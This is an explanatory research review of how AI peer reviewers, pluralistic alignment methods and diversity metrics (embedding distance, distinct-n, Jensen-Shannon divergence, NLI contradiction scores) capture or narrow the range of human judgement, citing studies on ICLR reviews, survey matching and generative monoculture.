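| Compared with one human review | Same part of the paper | Same criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Another human | 43.8% | 25.8% |
| One AI reviewer | 64.2% | 27.1% |
| Three AI reviewers together | 83.0% | 46.3% |

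One AI reviewer makes the same criticisms as a human reviewer about as often as a second human would. An editor who replaces one of three human reviewers with an AI therefore loses almost no variety in criticisms, and may gain some careful checking of code and statistics.

If three AI reviewers each independently had a 27 percent chance of making any given human criticism, together they would make 61 percent of those criticisms. They actually made 46.3 percent, about the same as the 47 percent expected from two independent reviewers. Some problems are easier for everyone to see, so three people would probably fall short of 61 percent too, and the models' similarity needn't explain the whole shortfall. The table also shows that the AI panel commented on most of the passages the human reviewer criticized, but often made a different criticism.

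AI reviewers also shared some weaknesses. The scientists' most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that the models didn't know what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis, although teams at CERN, the European physics laboratory, usually keep that material internal. A second reviewer with the same gap in its knowledge wouldn't correct the mistake.

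Larger panels have similar limits. Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, tested up to eight models from different families on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. Together, the eight models missed 33 to 47 percent of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised. Their errors in scoring papers were two to four times as correlated as people's, and their combined scores were only as good as those of 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026) points out that the measure of missed weaknesses leaves out problems that only the models found. By Kim, Yoon and colleagues' figures, those could be about a quarter of what AI reviewers write.

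A panel of both models and people makes the most of their differences, since an author could use advice from each. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three models' reviews with human ones and found many of the same major themes, but different priorities. The models complained more often that a paper hadn't compared its method with enough alternatives, while people worried more about how much computing the method needed.

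### Reviews that sound alike

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews, so researchers can look for the same effects outside an experiment. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026. A commercial detector had labelled 21 percent of them as fully AI-generated. Pairs of reviews of different papers had an average embedding similarity of 0.486 if both were labelled AI-generated and 0.467 among the rest. The gap is 0.29 standard deviations, which statisticians usually call small.

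The gap in similarity between AI and human reviews was much larger in a simulation where the researchers had AI agents review 60 of the papers. Reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882 when AI agents wrote them and 0.811 when humans did, a gap of 1.47 standard deviations. The agents also reused questions. The phrase "How does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7 percent of the papers, while humans' most common phrases appeared in reviews of fewer than 1 percent.

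Real AI-generated reviews come from thousands of people who use different models and prompts, which probably explains part of the contrast. The comparison group at ICLR also included reviews that people had written with some AI help. The result from real reviews comes from comparing reviews of different papers, so it suggests that AI reviews are somewhat generic but is weak evidence about whether two of them find the same problems in one paper. Even in the simulation, embedding similarity doesn't measure shared criticisms directly.

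According to Gusev, *Do AI Reviewers Converge?* (Hou et al., 2026) found that AI-generated reviews resemble one another more than human reviews do. *ScholarPeer* (2026) measured the diversity of reviews. Human committees scored 0.43, and a system that searches the literature and questions the paper in several steps scored 0.31. Models trained specifically to write reviews scored only 0.01 to 0.02, so running one of them again would give an editor almost nothing new.

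### Whether predicting decisions is a fair test

Baumann and colleagues also found that the simulated reviewers' scores agreed more with one another (a correlation of 0.49) than with human reviewers' scores (0.15). The AI scores were also higher, averaging 7.3 for GPT-5.1 and 6.1 for Claude, compared with 4.3 for human reviewers. However, Wei and colleagues found that individual models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores as closely as human reviewers' scores agreed with one another. The low correlation between AI and human scores in the first study may therefore reflect the particular agents it used more than AI reviewers in general.

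Baumann and colleagues tested how well human and AI review scores predicted which papers ICLR accepted, using 8,015 papers with at least one human and one AI-generated review. An accepted paper chosen at random had a higher average human score than a randomly chosen rejected paper about 82 percent of the time, and a higher average AI score 71 percent of the time. The researchers see this gap as a practical drawback of relying on similar reviewers.

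The comparison favours the human scores because they influenced the decisions. Area chairs, the senior researchers who recommend acceptance or rejection, also read the AI-generated reviews, so those scores had some influence too. But a paper had about four reviews on average and only one review in five was AI-generated, so the human average usually combined more opinions. Area chairs may also have given less weight to reviews that looked automated. The result shows that human scores matched the decisions more closely, but not that they were a better measure of the papers' merit.

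The same difficulty affects a more favourable result. *ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) had an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, review 1,963 ICLR 2025 submissions in several roles, such as theorist and experimentalist, and then combine the reviews. The combined verdict matched the conference's accept-or-reject decision 81.8 percent of the time, compared with 83.9 percent for the average human reviewer. The comparison probably understates how well the model did, because the human reviewers took part in those decisions and the model didn't.

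Wei and colleagues also had nine models act as area chairs. According to Newsroom America, all nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2 percent of submissions when they read AI reviews and on 5.8 percent when they read the original human reviews. A higher rate with AI reviews would be expected even if both sets of reviews were equally good, because the conference had based its decisions on the human ones.

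A fairer test would compare a reviewer's verdict with the decision of a second committee that never saw the review. The NeurIPS experiments had such committees, though their decisions were also noisy. Researchers can also insert a known error into a manuscript and see who finds it. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one such experiment, only one of 79 human reviews caught an inserted flaw, while GPT-4 could identify some of these flaws. Human reviews are a weak standard for judging coverage if people miss so many errors.

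### Repeated criticisms at ICLR

Gusev measured critique overlap directly, using nearly 300,000 ICLR reviews from 2020 to 2027. A language model listed the criticisms in each review and then grouped those that authors could answer with a single fix or reply. For two reviews that raise the sets of problems A and B, the overlap is

o(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

Dividing by the smaller set means that a short review scores 100 percent if a longer one contains all its points. From 2020 to 2025, the average stayed between 8.9 and 10.8 percent. It was 12.0 percent for ICLR 2026 and 21.3 percent for ICLR 2027, whose reviews became public in November 2026.

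| | ICLR 2026 | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Critique overlap | 12.0% | 21.3% |
| Criticisms per review | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Distinct problems in three reviews | 19.9 | 19.0 |
| New problems from the third review | 6.12 | 5.46 |

Overlap between reviews nearly doubled, but the number of distinct problems raised across three reviews fell by only about 5%. Most criticisms still appear in just one review, so the panel has kept most of its value. Overlap also rose, but by less, at NeurIPS, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and in two groups of journals.

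AI-generated text accounts for some of the repetition. Gusev ran MELD, an AI-text detector, on every review and compared reviews of the same paper, so that differences between papers couldn't affect the result. At ICLR, pairs of flagged reviews overlapped more than pairs of unflagged ones, by 3.0 points in 2024 and 2025 and by 4.5 points in 2026 and 2027. In a similar comparison in five journal sources, the gap was 5.4 points.

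Style might explain the gap if the matching model paired criticisms more readily when they were written in the same polished prose. Gusev had a model rewrite human reviews from before ChatGPT while keeping their points. Polishing the language raised overlap by 0.5 points, and rewriting each review from an outline raised it by 0.9, so style explains only a small part of the gap. The detector might also have flagged people who make common criticisms anyway. To test this, Gusev took reviews from 2020 to 2023, before reviewers could use ChatGPT, and treated the 45 percent with the highest detector scores as flagged. These reviews overlapped no more than the others in 2023, and less in the earlier years. A second detector gave similar gaps for recent reviews, though it flagged far fewer of them.

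Overlap between two unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8 to 14.5 percent, so flagged reviews don't explain the whole increase. If every pair had risen by the same amount, the total would have increased by 3.7 points instead of 9.3. The other 5.6 points are associated with flagged reviews, but Gusev warns that this breakdown is not an estimate of what AI caused. Overlap between unflagged reviews may have risen because some reviewers ask a chatbot for a paper's weaknesses and then write them up in their own words, which no text detector could identify.

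A change to the review form may also have contributed. ICLR asked for "weaknesses" in 2026 and "critical weaknesses" in 2027, which could have directed reviewers towards the same major problems. But the number of criticisms per review barely changed, so reviewers don't seem to have shortened their lists in response. The new form also can't explain why flagged reviews of a paper overlap more than unflagged ones, since all of the paper's reviewers used the same form.

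The exact levels are uncertain because nobody has checked the grouping step against human judgements. When three other models repeated the whole analysis on a sample, their estimates of overlap differed, but all three found a rise from 2026 to 2027 at least as large as the original model's on the same sample. The reviews from both years also date from before the discussion period ended, so reviewers could still revise them.

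If AI text keeps spreading through published reviews, it may affect future AI reviewers. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) found that training a model on AI-written reviews made its reviews of the same paper more alike. The study also cautions that more diverse reviews aren't necessarily better.

### The randomised trial at ICML

Kim, Deng and colleagues ran a trial at ICML 2026 whose results seem more reassuring at first. The conference had two policies for reviewers. One banned language models, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text, but not for finding weaknesses or writing reviews. Among papers whose authors would accept either policy, the organisers randomly moved 10 percent to the ban. They accepted 27.0 percent of the papers under the ban and 26.5 percent of the rest of this group, with average scores of 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews were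 about 7 percent longer when the policy allowed AI help.

These results don't contradict Gusev's, because the trial didn't measure critique overlap. Two panels can give the same average score while one finds twice as many distinct problems. The policy also mainly allowed help that should have little effect on overlap, such as polishing, which raised overlap by only half a point in Gusev's experiment.

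Many reviewers also broke the rules. In a survey afterwards, 22.5 percent of those under the ban said they had used a language model anyway, and 36.5 percent of those under the permissive policy admitted to a use that it prohibited. In a sample of reviews from people randomly assigned to a policy, a detector classified 48 percent as human-written under the ban and 35 percent under the permissive policy. The trial therefore measures the effect of announcing a policy, which may be much smaller than the effect of AI use. Public records don't show which policy applied to each review, but the organisers could calculate the critique overlap in both groups to see whether the policy changed how much reviewers repeat one another.

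### The case for AI reviewers

The strongest case for AI reviewers is that their reviews are now very good. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 review 124 papers that university researchers had sent to a service that pays experts well for feedback. GPT-5.5 and former journal editors judged the reviews without knowing which were human. The AI reviews scored higher on every measure and contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. Kim, Yoon and colleagues had found older models less accurate than the best human reviewers. That was the main weakness they found, and newer models may no longer have it.

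AI reviewers can also handle far more papers. Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, and the supply of careful reviewers didn't keep up. In 2026 AAAI, a general AI conference, added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. Survey participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including spotting technical errors, but thought the AI reviews were more likely to exaggerate minor problems. An AI review is a clear improvement for an author who would otherwise get a rushed human review or none, even if it resembles the reviews everyone else gets.

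AI scores may well be steadier than human ones, given how often the NeurIPS committees contradicted each other, though a steady reviewer can still make the same mistake every time. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026), a University of Auckland study, reports that the steadiest model gave the same score in all ten runs for only 56.5 percent of papers. That is a strict requirement, since a model with a 94 percent chance of giving a paper its usual score each time would meet it for only 54 percent of papers.

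King and Worthington compared one AI review with one human review, and say they didn't measure the collective effects of switching to AI. Suppose a paper has 20 problems, a human reviewer has a 25 percent chance of finding each one, and an AI reviewer finds 12. Three independent human reviewers would find between 11 and 12 on average, so the AI alone would slightly outperform them. Two more copies of the AI would add nothing, while two human reviewers would find between three and four of the remaining eight. If the AI found 19 of the 20, there would be little reason to involve anyone else.

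Nobody knows how many problems a real paper has, so researchers usually measure coverage against the criticisms that human reviewers made. On a benchmark by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, a GPT-5.4 reviewer limited to five criticisms matched 27 percent of the human criticisms that scientists had rated correct, important and well supported. Raising the limit to fifteen increased this to 42 percent with no loss of accuracy.

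The AI reviewer's coverage may matter less to editors as more authors use AI. Kim, Yoon and colleagues offer theirs as a free tool for checking manuscripts before submission. If authors fix everything it finds, an editor who runs the same model will get few new criticisms, and the remaining problems will mostly be ones the model tends to miss. A human reviewer who notices different problems then becomes more valuable, even if the AI writes the better review.

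## Cultural and moral judgement

Peer review needs less variety as reviewers improve, but questions about what people value still need a range of answers, however capable the AI systems become. A pollster who wants to know what Pakistanis think about protecting the environment needs the full distribution of opinion. A moderator who has to judge a joke needs to know who would find it offensive, and a student who asks whether it is wrong to eat meat should hear from more than one moral tradition. A single answer, even the most popular one, would not fully meet any of these requests.

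### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model can deal with such questions.

Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Developers may exclude some answers for safety.

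Steerable pluralism means faithfully adopting a specified perspective, such as that of a religion, a school of philosophy or a particular group.

Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population gives it. For a question x, a population G and every possible answer y,

P_model(y | x) = P_G(y | x)

Pollsters asked people in Pakistan whether protecting the environment should have priority even if it slows economic growth and costs some jobs. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30 percent completely agreed, 30 percent mostly agreed, 23 percent mostly disagreed and 16 percent completely disagreed.

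| Form | What the user asks for | A good result |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | The main views on the question | One reply that explains each position, including the duty to future generations and the need for jobs |
| Steerable | The view of a retired businessman in Lahore who puts jobs first | "Mostly disagree", with reasons such a man would recognise |
| Distributional | The answer of a random Pakistani adult, 100 times over | About 30, 30, 23 and 16 replies for the four options |

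An Overton-pluralistic model can give everyone the same reply, because that reply includes the range of views. A distributionally pluralistic model has to vary its replies from run to run. This makes it useful for simulating a survey but a poor adviser, since each user would get one view drawn at random. The two forms also treat small minorities differently. In the first row of the table, the view of the 16 percent who completely disagree gets a full explanation, while in the last row it gets about one reply in six.

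Varied answers are not enough for any of the three. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, suggest two checks on an Overton-pluralistic reply: the share of people's positions that it covers, and the share of its positions that people hold. If people hold five positions and a model lists six, four of which match, it covers 80 percent of people's positions, but a third of its list consists of positions that nobody holds. A steered model can fail similarly. Its answer may change a great deal when the prompt mentions an elderly Muslim and still be a caricature, so the tester has to compare it with what elderly Muslims say.

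### What a majority label leaves out

Developers train offensive-text detectors on examples labelled by several people, and they often keep only the majority label. If one comment offends all ten annotators and another offends six, both get the label "offensive" in the training data. A system that reproduces these labels perfectly will contradict four annotators on the second comment, and its developers will have no record that the annotators disagreed.

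The loss is more serious when the same people are outvoted every time. If three of the ten annotators belong to a minority and recognise a slur that the other seven have never heard, the majority will label every comment containing it "not offensive", and the system will learn to ignore the slur. Hiring a hundred annotators in the same proportions would give the same result.

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposes the term "human label variation" for disagreement that arises when a judgement is subjective or more than one answer is plausible. It argues that researchers should keep this information instead of discarding it. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) lists causes of disagreement, including missing context, slang, and differences in belief, values and expertise. Annotators also have no universally accepted definition of offensive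 language to apply.

Some variation is still error. The questions used to sort the sea-wall advisers help here too. An annotator who clicked the wrong button will probably choose differently next time, while one who knows the slur will give the same label again and can explain it. Developers can check for such patterns later only if they store each person's label, not just the majority's.

Ruiz (2026), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, tested two families of open-weight models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 VL, on social media content that people had labelled. The larger models tended to do best where the annotators agreed, but often did worse than medium-sized ones where the annotators disagreed. A company that chose a moderation model by its score on consensus labels could therefore pick the wrong one for content that people disagree about.

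Showing a model examples doesn't reliably help either. *Bridging the Gap* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four open models could reproduce the range of human labels for hate speech and offensive language. The models could produce several perspectives without examples in the prompt, but when given a few labelled examples, they often failed to capture the full range of human judgements. Neither study covers today's leading assistants.

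### Reviews that like every book

Models also narrow the range of opinion in ordinary writing. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, use the term generative monoculture for output that varies less than the human writing a model probably learned from. The definition requires a feature h, such as whether a review is favourable, and a measure of spread D, such as the standard deviation. Monoculture is present when

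D(h(x), x from the model) < D(h(x), x from people)

The researchers collected ten Goodreads reviews for each of 742 books and had several models write up to ten reviews of each. A classifier then labelled every review positive or negative. The human reviews were unanimously positive for 2.8 percent of the books, compared with 82.1 percent for Llama-2-chat's reviews and 100 percent for those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the prompt asked for a review in the style of a named person, the figures for the two GPT models fell only to 98.9 and 97.6 percent.

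The human figure is probably too low, because the classifier gets about 9 percent of cases wrong on a standard test, and a single mistake is enough to make a book's unanimous reviews look mixed. These errors can't explain a gap of 97 points. The models' reviews would not have helped a reader choose between books, though the models are from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be more critical.

The same researchers found that narrower output was often better in programming. Programs by GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet were correct more than twice as often as the average human entry and tended to run faster. They also used a smaller range of algorithms. That matters little to someone who needs one working program, but companies that all use similar code may share the same security holes.

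Lake and colleagues (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, interpret narrowing in general more favourably. They found that assistants tend to give longer replies that combine the content of several base-model replies, and that much of what is still lost is unhelpful or irrelevant text. On this account, the variety has moved inside each reply. For example, a single book review might praise the plot and criticise the ending, which a classifier limited to "positive" and "negative" would miss. This explanation doesn't apply when the model has to choose one option, as in a survey.

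### Comparing two spreads of opinion

Survey questions often have four or five options, so researchers need a way to compare whole distributions. A common choice is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It takes the average of the two distributions, measures how far each one is from that average, and takes the mean of the two results. If P is the distribution of people's answers and Q the model's,

M = (P + Q) / 2

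JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(P‖M) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / M(y)]

which grows as P puts more weight on answers that are rare in M. The result is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2, about 0.69, for two that have no answers in common. Many papers report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which has a maximum of 0.83. Both often go by the abbreviation JSD, and some authors use logarithms to base 2, so readers have to check which version a paper uses.

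Suppose that 60 percent of people answer yes and 40 percent no, while a model answers yes 90 percent of the time. The average of the two distributions is 75 percent yes and 25 percent no.

- For the people, 0.6 ln(0.6/0.75) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.25) = 0.054.
- For the model, 0.9 ln(0.9/0.75) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.25) = 0.072.

The divergence is the mean of these, 0.063, and the distance is its square root, 0.25. A model that always output "yes" would have a distance of 0.40.

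The distance can be low even when a model misses a minority view. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group that splits 70, 20 and 10 percent over three answers, and a model that predicts 70, 30 and 0. The distance is only 0.20, although the model leaves out the view of one person in ten. The measure also does not account for the order of the options, so moving people from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" counts the same as moving them to "completely disagree".

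### How closely models match national opinion

Wu, Chen and colleagues used this distance to compare models with GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of 2,088 questions from two large international surveys. Many of the questions were asked in several countries, which gives 28,763 question-country pairs. In 56.8 percent of the pairs, no option had the support of more than 60 percent of respondents, so any single answer would contradict at least 40 percent of them.

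The researchers loosely describe these pairs as having no clear majority, since they include a split of 58 to 42. The figure falls to 46.3 percent with a cutoff of 55 percent and rises to 66.0 percent with a cutoff of 65 percent, so divided opinion is common at any of these cutoffs.

Models tend to put too much weight on one option. When the researchers asked for the Pakistani view on the environment directly, 52 percent of the model's probability went to "mostly agree", compared with 30 percent of real respondents. Their remedy, also called Demographic Pluralism, builds an estimate from many simulated people and needs no survey answers:

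1. A model picks the traits that matter for the question. Age and gender always count, and education, religion and ethnicity are optional. Public statistics show which groups exist in the country.
2. A model invents a typical person for each group and writes up to three different opinions that such a person might hold.
3. A model answers the survey question from each of these viewpoints, and the software averages the probabilities, first within each group and then across groups.

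For the Pakistani question, this produced four groups and eleven viewpoints. One group's typical member was Abdul Rauf, a retired businessman from Lahore. In one version he sees nature as a gift from Allah and almost certainly agrees that the environment comes first, while in another his years in business taught him that jobs matter more, and he almost certainly disagrees. The final estimate was 28, 32, 23 and 17 percent, nearly identical to the real result.

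That example is unusually good, with a distance of 0.019. The table gives average distances for the whole dataset. Modular Pluralism, an earlier method, averages the answers of several models trained on text from different communities, such as left-wing and right-wing news readers.

| Model | Asked directly | Modular Pluralism | Demographic Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.322 | 0.329 | 0.287 |
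| Phi-3.5 | 0.418 | 0.337 | 0.267 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.391 | 0.355 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.408 | 0.337 | 0.276 |

When asked directly, three of the four models were about as far from public opinion as a model that always says yes to a question on which people split 60 to 40. The new method brought them close to a model that says yes to that question 90 percent of the time, which is a real improvement but still a large error. Simply telling the models to consider a country's different viewpoints before answering made three of the four worse.

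Most of the improvement comes from having several viewpoints. With Qwen2.5-7B, the distance was 0.306 with multiple viewpoints but no demographic groups, and 0.385 with the groups but only one viewpoint each, which was hardly better than asking directly. For all four models, removing the extra viewpoints worsened the results more than removing the groups did.

The simulated groups also seem only loosely tied to real ones. Weighting each group by its share of the population should improve an accurate simulation, but it gave slightly worse estimates than counting every group equally. Larger groups tended to have larger errors, and the researchers don't know why. They warn that the method should not replace surveys. All four models are small, so the results may not apply to the leading assistants.

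### Five countries and one accent

Preserving the differences between countries is a separate task from matching the spread of opinion within one. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, built a dataset for preserving these differences from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 92 countries. They took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and had language models turn their answers into about 500,000 realistic requests for advice, each with a reply that fits the respondent's values and one that doesn't. They then used DPO to train separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe.

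The researchers tested the results against a different source, the GLOBE study, which scored 62 societies from 1 to 7 on nine cultural dimensions such as assertiveness and respect for hierarchy. The models responded to 900 everyday dilemmas, and GPT-5 Mini scored the responses on the same dimensions. Training reduced the average error by amounts ranging from 15.7 percent for Japan to 27.7 percent for India. In a blind test, people from India, Brazil and Japan were also more likely to choose the adapted model's response as typical of their country. The overall probability was 66 percent, but the result for Brazil alone was not statistically significant. The researchers had picked dilemmas on which the two models differed most, so the preference would probably be weaker on ordinary requests.

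Yet the five models remained much more alike than the five countries. The average gap between two countries' real profiles was 0.494 points, while the gap between two adapted models was 0.089, about 18 percent as large.

Models can move closer to their targets and still stay close together. Suppose two countries score 3 and 5 on some dimension, and the original model scores 6 for both. Its average error is 2. If training produces a model for the first country that scores 4.6 and one for the second that scores 5, the average error falls to 0.8, but the gap between the models is 0.4 when it should be 2.

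The 18 percent figure compares countries' scores from a survey of middle managers with models' scores from an AI judge. If the judge rarely gave scores near the ends of the scale, any set of models would look similar. The comparison between training methods is more reliable because the same judge scored the models. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies kept 23 percent of the variation after one pass through the data and 30 percent after two. The dataset therefore contained more of the differences between countries than the DPO-trained models reproduced.

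### Averages and stereotypes

A model that exactly matched a country's average could still misrepresent most of its people. One Japanese participant in the PLURAL study said that Japanese society emphasises harmony, then added, "I personally place more importance on individual expression and human diversity." An assistant that assumed this person wanted advice about harmony would be stereotyping them, even if it described Japanese society accurately.

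Matching a country's full distribution of answers is better than matching its average, but it can still hide errors about groups within the country. Wu and Bodhwani describe two groups of equal size, in which 80 percent of the first and 20 percent of the second choose option A. A model that swaps these figures correctly predicts 50 percent for the country but is badly wrong about both groups. Researchers therefore need to check each group separately. When Wu, Chen and colleagues did this for Qwen2.5-7B, using survey records for 79 percent of their simulated groups, the average distance was 0.267 for groups and 0.211 for countries.

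These are reasons to include variation within groups, as the most successful part of Demographic Pluralism does. They are also reasons not to guess a user's values from their nationality, since a person who wants advice can say what matters to them. Statistics about Japan can still help a company plan a survey there.

### Views that are cruel or false

An accurate account of people's opinions will include some ugly ones. Agarwal and colleagues state that if a survey respondent thought men had more right to a job than women, or that bribery was justifiable, their software wrote training examples defending that position. They also found that their models' positions on gender equality changed very little, possibly because the original model's safety training limited the change. A developer may see that effect as a bias to correct or as a protection to keep.

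In many of these cases, the purpose of the request determines how the system should answer, as it does with the pollster's question about evolution. A sociologist studying attitudes to women's work needs an accurate count of hostile views, but a manager asking whom to hire doesn't need an answer sampled from the same distribution of views. Wu and Bodhwani similarly distinguish learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on it.

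Overton pluralism leaves out unreasonable answers, but Sorensen and colleagues define "reasonable" largely by popularity. An answer with weak evidence still counts as reasonable if enough people accept it. An answer can also count as correct because an overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds agree with it, which would have protected some terrible moral views in the past. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly chosen range of answers could create false balance, and suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has. A developer who follows this advice still has to decide which views to include.

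### When a user wants an answer

When someone asks whether to move an ageing parent into a care home, a good adviser would usually find out what the person cares about and then recommend something, perhaps mentioning the one consideration most likely to change the decision. Listing every tradition's view may not be what the person wants, and it can be a way of avoiding the question. Finding out the person's values first is closer to steerable pluralism than to the other two forms, and it works only if the model can adopt values other than its defaults, an ability that training can weaken.

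### Whose opinions count

Before a model can match a population, someone has to choose the population. Wu and Bodhwani consider whether a city should have more car-free streets. The relevant people might be the city's residents, the commuters who drive in, or those with limited mobility, and opinion could be split differently in each group. The choice is even harder for a general assistant. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population for a product like ChatGPT would be, but don't answer.

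Even a seemingly neutral choice of population, such as "everyone", does not settle how to weight people and countries. Suppose 80 percent of people favour a proposal in a country of 100 million, and 20 percent favour it in a country of 10 million. Support is about 75 percent if each person counts equally and 50 percent if each country does, and both figures are correct.

Survey estimates become less reliable as groups get smaller. A national survey of 1,200 people, divided by two sexes, four age bands and three levels of education, has an average of 50 people in each of its 24 groups. In a group of 50, an estimate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. A model trained to match such figures would learn differences that exist only by chance and reproduce them as if they were real differences between the groups.

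### The case for a single set of values

Some people would rather give an AI system one set of values to apply everywhere. They can point out that AI systems make decisions as well as express views, and that software screening job applicants can't treat women both equally and unequally in proportion to public opinion. Basic protections also lose much of their point if they depend on local opinion. A woman needs equal treatment more where most people believe that men have more right to a job than where few do, and a system that adopted local values would deny it to her.

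A published set of values also lets users predict how a system will behave and gives critics something specific to object to. A system that adopts each user's values offers no such standard, and may end up confirming what people already believe. Pluralists need common values too, because somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, which perspectives a model may adopt and whose opinions count, and those decisions rest on commitments such as tolerance and equal respect. Developers might as well state these commitments openly and apply them consistently.

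The argument is convincing for actions that affect other people's rights. It is much weaker for questions such as how much adult children owe their parents, where a society loses nothing if families reach different conclusions. The people who write the single set of values may also mistake their own customs for universal ones. Sorensen and colleagues cite several studies in which models' views resembled those of people who were male, white, American, liberal and wealthy. If every major assistant had the same bias, users elsewhere couldn't avoid it by switching assistants.

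A single set of values can include a commitment to describing other people's views accurately. The same assistant can tell a researcher how many people in a country think men deserve scarce jobs more than women, explain to a student the reasons people give for that view, and refuse to mark down a job applicant for being a woman.

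## How to measure disagreement

Forecasts are numbers and survey answers fall into fixed options, so error correlation and the Jensen–Shannon divergence can compare them directly. Free text is harder to compare. "Build the wall" and "Do not build the wall" give opposite advice in nearly the same words, while "Build the wall" and "A barrier should go up" give the same advice in different words. A good measure should give the first pair a higher disagreement score than the second, but several popular measures do the reverse.

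### Counting different words

The simplest measures count n-grams, which are runs of n words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of answers divided by the total number. With n = 1, the two opposite pieces of advice score 0.63 because they contain eight words, five of them different. The two that agree score 1 because all eight of their words are different.

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, found the same problem in sets of replies written by crowdworkers. In one set, the replies to a question about the first 20 minutes of an event ranged from "Pretty much everything" to "Why do you even care?" In another, five replies said in different words that nothing much had happened. Human raters could tell such sets apart, but distinct-n did not distinguish them.

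Long texts also tend to score lower than short ones, because common words recur. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2025) therefore compares samples of 40,000 n-grams from each model. Word counts are still a good way to find stock phrases and copied text.

### Averaging embedding distances

Most studies of convergence use the average embedding distance (1 minus the average cosine similarity). This measure handles paraphrase better than word counts do, but it can miss a reversal of meaning. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) found a similarity of 0.96 between an instruction to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness and one to administer it. Frias also tested a working AI system's safety check, which used cosine similarity to detect whether rewriting an instruction had changed its meaning. The check missed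 all 56 harmful changes.

Part of the problem is that reversing an instruction takes a word or two, while restating it faithfully usually changes most of the words. Frias therefore built pairs in which reversals and paraphrases shared the same number of words with the original. On these, the two best of nine embedding setups rated the paraphrase as closer in 79 to 90 percent of comparisons. The test had only ten pairs of each kind, but it suggests that some embeddings capture reversals and that differences in wording usually obscure them.

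Averaging the distances between ideas can also make four ideas repeated four times each look more diverse than 16 different ideas. In *Measuring Diversity*, Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) place 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. The average distance between points is 0.91, the highest possible, if four points sit in each corner, but only 0.71 if the points form an even grid.

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 21 embedding measures could correctly rank sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. The sets differed in how many topics they covered, how evenly they covered them, or how far apart the topics were. Several measures beat average distance on all three, and the results for average distance changed with the embedding model. The paper advises against using it. The ranking of measures may not carry over to twenty answers to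 one prompt, but a finding of convergence is safer if it holds with a second measure and a second embedding model.

### Testing for contradictions

A natural language inference (NLI) classifier predicts whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022) turns these predictions into a score for a set of answers. The score is the sum over all ordered pairs of answers, counting +1 for a contradiction, −1 for an implication and 0 for neither. A refined version weights each prediction by the classifier's confidence.

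The table shows how well three measures and human raters identified how diverse each set of replies was meant to be. In the first test, crowdworkers varied their wording every time but varied the content only when asked to. In the second, a language model wrote the replies at different temperatures.

| Measure | Correlation with varied content | Correlation with temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.34 | 0.89 |
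| Average embedding distance | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Contradictions, weighted by confidence | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Human raters | 0.63 | 0.81 |

The differences between 0.59, 0.62 and 0.63 are too small to rank those methods. Distinct-n follows temperature closely because, as Tevet and Berant conclude, temperature mostly changes the form of a text and not its content. A developer who raises the temperature and gets a higher distinct-n may have changed only the phrasing.

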